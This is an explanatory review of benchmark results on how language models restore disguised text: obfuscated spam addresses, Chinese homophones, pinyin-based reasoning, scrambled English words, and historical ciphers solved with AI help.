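Suppose a message has 60 characters, 17 of which form the address moss.kelvin7.test, and a model gets one character wrong. Its character error rate on that message is 1/60, or 1.7%. A mistake in the greeting does no harm, but if the model writes kelvin1 instead of kelvin7, the address is wrong. The error rate is the same in both cases. Across a hundred such messages with one mistake in each, it would still be 1.7% whether the model restored all the addresses correctly or none of them.

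A high error rate is also ambiguous. An empty answer to a 60-character message counts as 60 character errors, the same as one wrong character in each of 60 messages. If failed answers are scored as empty, a 16% error rate could mean that the model makes some errors in nearly every message, or that it restores most messages well and returns nothing for about one in six.

### Results for ten models

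The last column of the table is full reconstruction divided by address accuracy. This is the share of messages that a model restored completely, among those where it got the address right.

| Model | Address accuracy | Full reconstruction | Character error rate | Fully restored, given the right address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 66.1% | 1.62% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 73.3% | 1.11% | 78% |
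| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 65.7% | 1.64% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 65.6% | 1.59% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 45.7% | 16.01% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.2% | 43.7% | 10.69% | 61% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 62.9% | 38.4% | 14.14% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.9% | 19.9% | 17.11% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 39.1% | 25.3% | 11.79% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 20.19% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 restored the most addresses, but only 33 more than GPT-5.6 Sol out of 3,600 items. That order could easily change with another set of messages, because the gap is small and the items are not all independent (they come in groups of six that share an address). GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in full reconstruction is much larger, at about 260 items.

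Two models can have similar character error rates but differ widely in how often they recover the web address. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 have error rates of 1.59% and 1.64%, but Kimi K3 missed the address in about 555 items and Opus 4.8 in about 254. They still fully reconstructed almost the same number of messages, because Kimi K3 was more likely to get everything else right when it had the right address. Opus 4.8 is clearly the better choice of the two for finding the websites, but there is no strong reason to prefer either for producing readable transcripts.

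The same mismatch appears lower in the table. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 have similar error rates, about 16% and 17%, but GPT-5.2 restored 73.4% of the addresses and Kimi K2.5 only 39.9%. Qwen3.6 Plus has a lower error rate than GPT-5.2 but restored only slightly more than half as many addresses.

Newer models usually did better than older ones in the same family. GPT-5.4 missed 5% of the web addresses, down from 27% for GPT-5.2, and Kimi K3 missed 15%, down from 65% for Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6 did worse than the older K2.5.

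The table's scores combine all six recipes, so it is unclear whether sound, lookalikes or layout caused most of the mistakes. The test also has no undisguised version of each message for comparison, unlike Wang and colleagues' moderation experiments. Some of the missing addresses in the table could therefore come from models that failed to follow the answer format and would have failed on plain messages as well.

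### Why an address is harder to restore than a word

Restoring an address is hard partly because every character has to be right. If a model got 1.6% of characters wrong at random, it would restore a 17-character address perfectly only about 76% of the time (0.984^17 ≈ 0.76). Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 both did better than that, so their mistakes probably clustered in a minority of messages or fell mostly outside the address. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that models misread characters in addresses more often than other characters.

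There is also a reason to expect more mistakes in addresses, which is that context offers less help. Restoration is a kind of inference. For any candidate original,

P(original | disguised text) ∝ P(original) × P(disguised text | original)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely anyone is to write the candidate, and the second is how likely the disguise is to turn it into the text the model received. With 加薇信, the first factor is enough to identify the original, because people very often write 加微信 ("add on WeChat") and almost never write 加 ("add") followed by 薇, the name of a plant. A language model learns which texts are likely, so it is well suited to this kind of correction.

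With an invented name, the first factor is nearly the same for every candidate. For example, kelvin7 is about as likely as kelvin1, so the guess depends on what the character looks like. If a symbol looks equally like a 7 and a 1, the best guess is right half the time. Two such symbols leave four candidates, and the best guess is right a quarter of the time. An address made of ordinary words falls somewhere in between, as does one that matches the rest of the message, such as a name containing "poker" in an invitation to gamble.

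An experiment on reading text from pictures shows the same contrast. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested the text-recognition model DeepSeek-OCR on words with scrambled letters. The model correctly read "ayreadl" as "already", but it read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Given random letters such as "EYuoV qUtjpy", it produced "E'vuol u'qtippy", which resembles syllables but is neither the input nor a word.

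These are single examples from one model, and they concern images, but the "expected" case suggests a risk for web addresses. Fraudulent sites often use a deliberate misspelling of a well-known name. A model that corrects the misspelling will produce a plausible address that belongs to the real company.

Speech recognition has a similar problem with unusual names, which engineers address by supplying more evidence. Kumar and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *RECOVER* that a program given only a transcript has little evidence for recovering a name missing from it. Their system compares several alternative transcripts of the same recording and looks up names that might fit. It cut the word error rate within names by up to 49% compared with the original transcripts. A platform could similarly compare a restored address with those in its records, but this would not help with newly registered sites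 that are not yet in them.

Disguises are also harder to undo when combined. The best measurements of this come from computer code, where attackers hide addresses from security software. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to list the web addresses, domain names, IP addresses and files in 634 malicious scripts without running the code. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same series as GPT-5.6 Sol, found 91.7% of the items that appeared in plain form. The three strongest models found only 31% to 46% of the items that a script assembles through its own logic.

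Kim and colleagues also counted the standard operations, such as joining pieces of text or decoding them, that each item required. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 89.4% of the plain items, 88.3% of those that needed one rearrangement of visible characters, and 80.0% of those that needed one decoding step. Its score fell to 69.2% with two operations and to 23.8% with three or more, although there were only 21 such cases. Breaking an address over several lines is most like the rearrangement, which hardly affected this model's score. But scripts are much longer than messages, and nobody expects a person to read the address in them at a glance, so the percentages themselves don't apply to messages.

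Models can fail to copy even undisguised text. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to make exact copies of strings between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. Each string used only two different symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three models often made mistakes, especially on long strings with many repetitions. Wen and colleagues argue that the models partly find their place by matching the last few symbols they wrote with the same sequence in the original, which fails when that sequence occurs in many places. A web address is far shorter than these strings and usually has little repetition, so this weakness probably accounts for few of the errors in RiskChainBench.

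### Does exact matching reject good restorations?

Addresses should be scored by exact match, because a nearly correct address is as useless as a wrong one. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) applies the same rule to email addresses and phone numbers because an attacker can't use one that contains a mistake. The rule is harder to apply to full web addresses, since two different strings can lead to the same place. Kim and colleagues, for example, ignored the query string (the part after a question mark) when they scored web addresses, because changing it does not change which server and page the script contacts. RiskChainBench avoids the problem by using bare names without page paths or query strings, and by checking whether the model's answer leads to the right website.

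Exact matching is much stricter on the rest of the message. The meaning is essentially unchanged if a model restores 加微信 ("add WeChat") as 加我微信 ("add me on WeChat"), or if it writes a full stop instead of an exclamation mark. Either difference would stop the output from counting as a full reconstruction.

The results suggest that many of the failures are near misses. GPT-5.4 restored the address in about 1,050 items that it did not fully reconstruct. Its overall character error rate was 1.62%. Even if all the wrong characters were in the 34% of items that it failed to reconstruct, they would make up 4.8% of the text there, or about three characters in a 60-character message. Some of those items may have no wrong characters, because full reconstruction also requires the model to identify the sender's purpose correctly.

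But a small difference isn't always harmless. Three wrong characters could change an access code or remove the word "not". A score based on similarity of meaning would miss some of these mistakes, and the character error rate counts them like any other error. A more informative test would require exact matches for addresses, codes and amounts of money, and have people judge whether the rest of the text keeps its meaning. Without such a test, full reconstruction is best read as a lower limit on how many messages a model restored acceptably.

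Address accuracy is strict in another way, since it counts only the model's first guess. When a disguised character has two plausible readings, a good answer would list both addresses so that an investigator could check each. Liu and colleagues also calculate a score that accepts the right address anywhere in the list, but they use the first guess for the chained test, in which a wrong address cancels the website result. Scoring only the first guess suits an automatic system that opens one address and reports what it finds, but it underrates a model whose list goes to a person.

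### Email addresses

The messages in RiskChainBench are synthetic, and their disguises are mostly Chinese. Web addresses in most countries use the same Latin letters and digits, so the findings on addresses should apply to other languages better than those on homophones. Many researchers disguise the email addresses on their academic homepages, and these addresses allow a partial check in other languages.

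Amsalem and Berger (2026) ran such a test in *Deobfuscating Academic Email Addresses*, presented at MADWeb, a workshop on web security. They selected the 100 professors who had published most often at two leading security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found each one's email address by hand. They then asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for each address under two conditions, one giving only the professor's name and the other adding the source code of the homepage. They repeated each question five times in separate sessions, which gave 500 answers per model in each condition.

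| Model | Homepage supplied | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | No | 156 | 9 | 335 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Yes | 443 | 46 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 46 | 2 | 452 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 376 | 118 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 395 | 82 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 403 | 96 | 1 |

With the homepage, the models gave the right address in 75% to 89% of their answers. Those figures include addresses the models could have given without restoring anything. Gemini was right 395 times out of 500 without the page, and only eight more times with it. It must have memorised, looked up or guessed many of the addresses. Guessing is easy when a university gives everyone an address of the form firstname.lastname, and well-known professors' addresses appear in many papers. ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many correct answers with the page, but it had refused two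 thirds of the requests without it, so the increase reflects fewer refusals as well as better information.

The ranking also depends on whether the two conditions are pooled. Amsalem and Berger pooled them and ranked Gemini first, ahead of ChatGPT and Claude. But ChatGPT was the most accurate when the models were given the page to read, which is the condition closer to restoration. The paper's abstract gives percentages of 74%, 60% and 40%, while its counts give 80%, 60% and 42%.

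Supplying the homepage reduced refusals across the three models from 810 to 18, but wrong answers rose from 93 to 260. The share of correct addresses among those the models gave fell from 87% to 82%. The models made up some of the wrong addresses by following a common naming pattern. Amsalem and Berger examined the errors for 53 professors and attributed about 15% of Gemini's to failed guesses of this kind, compared with about 10% of ChatGPT's and 7% of Claude's. More than 40% of Gemini's errors came from misreading "at" and "dot", the most familiar disguise, while ChatGPT and Claude had more trouble with the page's code and with images.

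Kim and colleagues found that when smaller models couldn't work out an address hidden in a script, they often returned one of the examples from their instructions instead.

If a program acts on a model's output, a wrong address is worse than a missing one. A message sent to a wrong email address may reach a stranger, and a moderation system that opens a wrong web address may find a harmless site and clear the sender. RiskChainBench's address accuracy measure scores both wrong and missing addresses as zero, so two models with equal results could differ a lot in how safe they are to use. The benchmark does use made-up .test names, which remove most of the advantage that models in the email study got from memory and naming patterns.

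*Beyond "[at]"* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2026) provides evidence on newer models from a system that collected email addresses from computer scientists' homepages in September 2026. The system first applied fixed rules. If these found nothing reliable, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3 read the page independently, and Claude Opus 5.5 decided between them when they disagreed. If there was still no address, an agent running on Sonnet 5.5 followed links and searched the site. The system found addresses for 17,712 scholars, 75.3% through the rules, 14.6% through the models' reading and 10.1% through the agent.

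Two people who had not worked on the system checked 143 of the pages, and the system's answers exactly matched theirs on 132 (92%). Of the 11 mismatches, six were addresses that only the people found and five were addresses that only the system found, so the system seems rarely to have misspelt an address it found. However, the 92% is for the rules, the models and the agent together, and it includes pages with undisguised addresses and pages with no address.

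Most of the disguises were also milder than those in RiskChainBench. Huang, Li and Liu found that 53.8% of the scholars gave their address in plain form. They estimated that a program that looks only for ordinary email addresses would cover 52.1% of the scholars, and that adding a fixed list of replacements, such as @ for "at", would raise that to 75.3%. Lookalike characters appeared in only 0.5% of the addresses disguised with symbols or words. About 4% of the scholars left something for the reader to work out, such as a description that begins with "my surname". Addresses of this type made up 17.3% of those the models recovered, compared with 0.7% of those the rules recovered.

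## Do models work out a disguise or recognise one they have seen before?

A model that restores 加薇信 to 加微信 ("add on WeChat") may have worked out the answer or already known it. 薇信 is an established disguise, so a large training set probably contains it many times, sometimes near the normal spelling in the same text. A model could learn that 薇信 means WeChat as it learns that "u" means "you" in a text message, without relying on 薇 and 微 sounding alike. It could instead infer the original from the sound of 薇 and from what people usually ask each other to add.

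Inference also depends on memory, since the model must have learned how 薇 sounds and that 加微信 is a common phrase. It differs from recognition because the model derives the original from these general facts instead of having stored the disguised and original forms as a pair.

Both explanations predict that a model will succeed on a familiar disguise, but their predictions differ for a new one. Suppose a spammer replaces 薇 with 葳, a much rarer character that is also read wēi. A model that depends on stored pairs should usually fail, because it has no pair for this substitution. A model that infers the original from sound and context should do about as well as before, because neither has changed. A model that does some of each should score lower than before, but above zero.

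### Known homophones and invented variants

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this comparison with a collection called HomoP-CN. Three native speakers chose 365 homophones that people had used on the Chinese social platforms Weibo and Tieba between 2010 and 2025. One is 蕉绿 (jiāolǜ), literally "banana green", which sounds like 焦虑, "anxiety". A program made four new variants of each homophone by swapping in other common characters, some with the same sound and some with a different tone.

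The researchers gave four models each item without a surrounding sentence and asked for the original word. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The other two are much smaller and normally answer directly.

| Input | Example | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known homophone | 蕉绿 jiāolǜ | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.6% | 5.2% |
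| One character replaced, same sound | 蕉律 jiāolǜ | 63.6% | 42.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| All characters replaced, same sound | 浇律 jiāolǜ | 51.5% | 33.7% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| One character replaced, tone changed | 绞绿 jiǎolǜ | 53.7% | 38.6% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| All characters replaced, tones changed | 搅侣 jiǎolǚ | 37.0% | 34.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The cleanest comparison is between 蕉绿 and 蕉律, because they sound identical and differ by only one character. A model working purely by sound should restore both equally often, while one relying purely on stored pairs should almost never restore 蕉律. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both scored about 20 points lower on the second, a drop of roughly a quarter for DeepSeek-R1 and a third for o3-mini. The two small models' scores fell by more than half. Familiarity mattered for all four models, but the larger ones could still restore many homophones they had probably never seen.

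Even this comparison may understate the role of memory, since 蕉律 still contains half of the known homophone 蕉绿, and a model could loosely match it to that stored form. Three of the four models in the table did better when one character changed its tone than when every character changed and the sound stayed the same. This is some sign of such matching, because a model working by sound should find the exact sound easier. But a change of tone can also bring a variant closer to the original word. For example, 鸭梨 (yālí), "pear", is a common way to write 压力 (yālì), "pressure", and its variant 鸭莉 (yālì) has the same tones as 压力.

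Changing the tones can also make the puzzle harder or give it a second reasonable answer. For example, 杯具 (bēijù, "cup") stands for 悲剧 ("tragedy"), but one of its variants, 贝具 (bèijù), sounds exactly like 被拒 ("to be rejected"). A model that answered 被拒 would have reasoned well from the sound but been marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 83.3% to 37.0% therefore reflects both the loss of a familiar form and the greater difficulty of the new one. Human scores on the same variants would help separate the two effects.

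DeepSeek-R1 led o3-mini, the other larger model, by 21 points on the known homophones but by only 2.5 points when every character and tone had changed. Ma and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on more Chinese text. That would explain why its lead shrank if much of it came from knowing Chinese internet slang, which helps less with invented forms.

### The consistency ratio

To measure how far a model's success extends to new forms, Ma and colleagues define a consistency ratio. Let C be the set of known homophones that the model restores, and for each homophone h in C let v(h) be the number of its four variants that the model also restores. Then

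consistency ratio = (1 ÷ |C|) × sum over C of v(h) ÷ 4

In the paper's illustration, a model correctly restores the known homophone 蕉绿 and two of its four variants, 蕉律 and 绞绿. It turns 浇律 into 交律, which is not a word, and 搅侣 into 交友, "make friends". This homophone therefore contributes 0.5. Suppose the model also restores two other known homophones, and restores all four variants of one but none of the other. Its consistency ratio is then (0.5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5. A homophone whose known form it failed to restore would not count, even if it restored some of the variants.

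Each model's ratio cannot exceed its average accuracy on variants divided by its accuracy on known homophones, because a variant counts towards the ratio only if the model also restored the known homophone. This limit is about 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 (0.514 ÷ 0.833), 0.60 for o3-mini, 0.42 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen, though Llama's is based on only 19 restored homophones.

Ma and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of memorisation. But some variants are ambiguous, so even a careful person who knew all 365 homophones might score below 1. The ratio is therefore better for comparing models, which all face the same variants, than for measuring how much any one of them memorises.

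The models also found it harder to restore a homophone that is itself a real word, such as 鸭梨 ("pear"), than a meaningless one such as 蕉绿. They did worst when the disguise had fewer characters than the original, as in 酱紫 for 这样子 ("like this"), which imitates fast speech. Both small models failed on all of these. Ma and colleagues had expected models to rely more on memory when the original word was common, but found little connection. Similarity in sound mattered more. When a homophone sounded less like the original, models that restored it were less likely to restore its variants too, as one would expect if models memorise the pairs they can't easily work out.

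### A sentence helps, but not every time

People rarely see a disguised word on its own, so Ma and colleagues also put each known homophone into a short sentence, and then added other kinds of help.

| Input | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone alone | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.6% | 5.2% |
| In a sentence | 89.6% | 72.3% | 29.3% | 5.8% |
| Sentence and pinyin | 89.6% | 72.3% | 26.9% | 3.6% |
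| Sentence and a request to reason in steps | 87.1% | 71.8% | 27.7% | 9.9% |
| Sentence and solved examples | 91.0% | 73.2% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentence and examples with a person's reasoning | 91.0% | 76.2% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

The sentence narrows the choice of words, as it does for a human reader. With it, DeepSeek-R1 restored 40 of the 61 homophones it had missed, but got 17 wrong that it had restored before. o3-mini restored 62 it had missed and got 25 wrong that it had restored before. The net gains of 6 and 10 points therefore understate how many answers changed, much as overall accuracy did in the moderation experiments.

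Asking the models to reason step by step helped only Llama, compared with giving them the sentence alone. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini already reason before answering, so the request may have added little except another chance to make a mistake. For example, one model correctly restored 非珠牛 to 非主流 ("non-mainstream") when it saw the word alone. When it was given a sentence about music that young people like and told to reason, it split the word in two, read the first part as "Africa", decided that 牛 ("cow") was a mistake for 鼓 ("drum") and answered "African drum". That answer fits the sentence well but sounds little like the disguised word.

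Solved examples helped more, especially with the small models. Examples worked best when a person explained the pinyin, the changed characters and the reason for choosing the original. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 40.0%, less than half of what DeepSeek-R1 scored without any help.

A language model had written the sentences, so Ma and colleagues also tested ten of the homophones in real Weibo sentences, giving the models the most helpful kind of example. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did about as well on these as on the machine-written sentences, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80% to 64% and Llama from 30% to 12%.

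If the task is mainly about sound, it is surprising that supplying pinyin doesn't help. One explanation is that the larger models have already learned the pinyin, so supplying it adds no information. Another is that many internet homophones are only approximate, so the pinyin of the disguise differs from that of the original. An experiment with exact homophones is a better test of whether models can use sound at all.

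### The route through pinyin

In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) replaced every character in four-character Chinese idioms with another that has the same pronunciation, including the tone. For example, 身临其境 (shēn lín qí jìng), "feeling as if one were really there", became 呻鳞骑竟, roughly "groan, fish scale, ride, unexpectedly". A program built 1,098 of these strings. Nobody would write them in ordinary text, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised them, and their meaning gives no clue to the idiom. A correct answer is therefore much less likely to come from a memorised pair than it is with variants of popular slang.

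Yue and colleagues first asked the models to name the idiom directly from the string. They then tested the two steps of the task separately: writing the string's pinyin, and naming the idiom from its pinyin. The table's last column is the product of the success rates on these two steps, an estimate of how often a model would succeed if it did one after the other.

| Model | String to idiom, directly | String to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Both steps, estimated |
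|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 15.2% | 95.6% | 82.6% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 56.3% | 97.2% | 89.7% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 80.7% | 93.0% | 96.2% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-72B restored only 35.1% of the idioms directly, but it wrote the correct pinyin for 95.5% of the strings and found the idiom from correct pinyin 95.4% of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, it could restore about 91% (0.955 × 0.954) by writing down the pinyin first. The model could do each step almost every time but usually failed to combine them when restoring an idiom directly.

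One likely reason is that almost no text links 呻鳞骑竟 directly to 身临其境. Dictionaries and textbooks print both characters and idioms next to their pinyin, so a model can learn those two links. A model that answers at once has to connect them through the sound without writing it down. If it writes "shēn lín qí jìng" first, the pinyin becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to get from the pinyin to the idiom, which it does well.

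DeepSeek-R1 used pinyin in its written reasoning. For 呻鳞骑竟, it listed each character's pinyin, joined the syllables and then searched for a matching idiom. Its score of 97.7% is therefore "direct" only in the sense that nobody told it to use pinyin. Native speakers also scored close to 100%, probably without needing to spell out the pinyin.

Yue and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly with the Qwen3 family, where they could switch it on and off in the same model. Reasoning raised idiom recall from 37% to 98% in the largest version and from 8% to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter version, but the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored zero either way. Reasoning can combine facts that a model knows, but it can't supply missing pronunciations or idioms. In the same study, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters wrote the correct pinyin for only 4.9% of the strings, so working from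 the pronunciation would hardly have helped it.

Written reasoning can also justify a wrong answer. Given 案怖臼颁 (àn bù jiù bān), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found the right syllables but not the idiom 按部就班, which means doing things in their proper order. It made up 安步就班 instead, then wrote that this was a real idiom and gave it a meaning. A dictionary check would have exposed the mistake.

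When Yue and colleagues asked for five single characters with the same sound as a given one, going through pinyin had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.9% directly, while the accuracies of its two steps multiplied to 95.3%. Dictionaries list single characters by sound, so models can learn those groups directly. This fits the idea that a model needs the extra step only when it has no stored link to use.

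Idioms are also a convenient target, since only a few thousand are common. The benchmark has a more varied task based on puns, in which a model must find the odd word in a sentence and name the word it replaces. DeepSeek-R1 found 99.0% of the puns but recovered only 81.3% of the original words. Qwen2.5-72B found 96.5% and recovered 53.0%. A model can evidently spot a word that doesn't belong without being able to name the original.

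Approximate homophones are harder still. In another task, the models chose which of four words sounded most like a given word (guessing would score about 25%). With reasoning on, the largest Qwen3 model scored 99% when the right answer differed only in one tone, but 45% when it differed in an initial consonant, as 单位 (dānwèi) does from 摊位 (tānwèi). People hear d and t as similar, but pinyin writes them as different letters, so a model has to know separately that they sound alike. Text disguised with approximate homophones that change an initial consonant may therefore be harder for models to read than text that changes only tones.

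All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Those available in late 2026 probably score higher, at least when they have time to reason. The gap between quick answers and answers that go through pinyin is likely to last longer than these scores, because companies still have a reason to turn reasoning off when they check large numbers of messages.

### Teaching a small model the steps

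If small models fail because they don't take the right steps, training might teach them those steps. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PhonoThink* with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weak models in their homophone experiments. They wanted the model to find the suspicious word in a sentence, write its pinyin, list similar-sounding words that fit the sentence, and choose the best one.

The model was first trained on separate exercises in pinyin, similar-sounding words and filling in blanks, and on about 2,900 complete solutions. A larger Qwen model had written most of the reasoning in these solutions, and people had checked it. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems and received a separate reward for each correct step as well as for the final answer.

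| Model | Artificial disguises | Real internet homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| After the exercises only | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| After the complete solutions only | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| After both | 60.8% | 27.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 78.6% | 59.9% |

Training raised accuracy on artificial disguises like those in the training data from 17.0% to 66.2%, almost as high as the 71.9% scored by a Qwen model about ten times the size without this training. On real internet homophones, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 35.8%. Part of this smaller gain came from practice on real examples, because the reinforcement learning used a fifth of each real collection and the model was tested on the rest. Before that stage, the model had trained only on artificial disguises, and had gained 7 points on real homophones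 and 44 on artificial ones.

On their own, the separate exercises improved the model's pinyin and its choice of similar-sounding words, but lowered its accuracy on real homophones from 20.6% to 6.0%. The complete solutions alone left that accuracy unchanged. Only the two together improved it. This agrees with the idiom experiment, in that a model needs both the facts about sound and practice in using them in the right order.

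Ma and colleagues point to differences in sentence length and in how common the words are as possible causes of the weak transfer. Another may be that the real homophones include established slang, which a person would often recognise without analysing it. Practice in working out disguises can't replace knowing a term whose sound has drifted far from the original, such as 阔落 (kuòluò) for 可乐 (kělè), "cola".

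### Scrambled words in English

English has fewer exact homophones, but readers can also recover a word when its letters are in the wrong order. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, do this. They scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and last in long English words, so that "relationship" became "relatinioshp". In other versions they replaced some or all of the surrounding words with blanks. They used 7,556 examples in total.

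The researchers compared the model's internal representation of the scrambled word with its representation of the correct spelling, rather than asking it for the original word. Each representation is a list of numbers. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer they calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

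In the first layer, the model's representation of a scrambled word had almost nothing in common with that of the original. The similarity grew from layer to layer. When a quarter of the inner letters had moved, it came close to 1 by the last layer, but when all of them had, it reached only about 0.5. Blanking out the other words made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from other tokens, concentrated on the pieces of the scrambled word. More heads did so as the scrambling increased.

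The models are unlikely to have stored every scrambled form of every long word, so they seem to infer the word from its letters. It is less clear how well this would work on an unfamiliar kind of damage. Scrambling is partly familiar, because ordinary typing errors often swap neighbouring letters and a model will have seen millions of them.

Context had only a small effect here, but in the Chinese results a sentence raised o3-mini's accuracy by 10 points. This may be partly because a long scrambled word keeps all its letters and usually has only one solution, while a Chinese syllable can stand for dozens of characters. Llama also reads from left to right, so when the researchers took their measurement, only the words before the scrambled one could have helped. A model that answers after reading the whole sentence can use the later words too. The study therefore shows what Llama does with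 a word as it reads it, but is weaker evidence of what a reasoning model can recover when it goes back over the text.

### Ciphers as a test of new rules

Ciphers help separate memory from inference, because a researcher can choose a familiar or an unfamiliar rule while keeping the procedure the same. They are not disguised text in the sense used here. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "add" into "nqq". Internet forums have long used this method, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Moving each letter two places turns "add" into "cff" and is no harder, but people rarely use it.

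*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded rot-13 better than the two-place shift. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for sentence length, token count and the probability of the text. A program that follows the rule would do equally well on both shifts, so these models were relying partly on having seen rot-13, the common one, before.

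That finding is now out of date, and later tests use a wider range of rules. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers nine, from letter shifts and Morse code to RSA and AES, modern encryption methods designed to make text unreadable without a key. Failure on RSA or AES is therefore little evidence of how well a model reasons. *CipherBank* (2025), another decryption test, found a large gap between ordinary chat models and models trained to reason.

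Models find a cipher harder to undo when its key changes every time than when it is a named cipher, even if the type of cipher is old and simple. *Rashid* (2026) studies how models learn an unknown language from a few examples. The researchers made "new" languages by consistently replacing each letter of an existing language with another. To check that the model wasn't just undoing the cipher, they told it that the text was enciphered and asked it to identify the language and recover the original.

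The model sometimes guessed the language correctly, but its deciphered text was close to random. It scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences match the correct text. The model often took the word meanings the researchers had supplied and translated them into the language it had guessed, producing something plausible without deciphering anything. Such ciphers are usually broken by counting how often each letter occurs, which takes a fair amount of text, and the model had little. The result therefore doesn't show that language models in general can't break them.

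### What long reasoning and tools change

By the autumn of 2026, models could solve much harder ciphers when they had time, text to work on and the ability to run programs. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an October 2026 AFP report published by The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

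The letter has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Cryptographers call its system homophonic because a common letter has several interchangeable signs, which makes simple letter counts much less useful. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church supplied one image and one prompt. The model transcribed the signs and searched the web, where it found a partial key that a historian had published without linking it to this letter. The key gave the meaning of 33 signs, which made up about a third of the text.

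For the rest, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own solver based on simulated annealing, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*. Such a program starts with a guess at the key, makes small random changes and scores the resulting text, for example by how closely it resembles real French. It keeps most changes that improve the score, and early on it also accepts some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor key that no single change can improve.

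The model probably didn't recall the solution from a stored copy of the deciphered letter, since it is unlikely that anybody had read the message since 1809. It worked the solution out with help, combining knowledge of French and old ciphers with a key from the web and a program that could test far more possibilities than the model could write out as text. The result is easy to check, because a wrong key would almost never produce coherent sentences that fit the history, and Napoleon's surviving correspondence describes what the letter should contain.

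That check is largely missing for an invented web address, because a wrong character leaves an equally plausible name. Length also matters, because a solver can test a guess in many places across 1,300 signs, while a spam message may use each substitution only once. Tomokiyo similarly expects some of the remaining historical ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant material to work from.

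The old ciphers also belong to known types, even though their keys were lost. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Cipher Bench*, tested whether models can discover how a code works. They designed 40 original picture puzzles, each with one to three line drawings and no explanation of the rule. Models had an hour per puzzle and could write and run programs, but not use the internet. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 26.7%.

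At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 80.0% of the puzzles about folding, rotating and similar operations, where the drawings usually show what to do, but none of those that required finding a new rule from examples. Across eight models and all their settings, only 5 of 870 attempts at the rule-finding puzzles succeeded, and some of those were lucky guesses.

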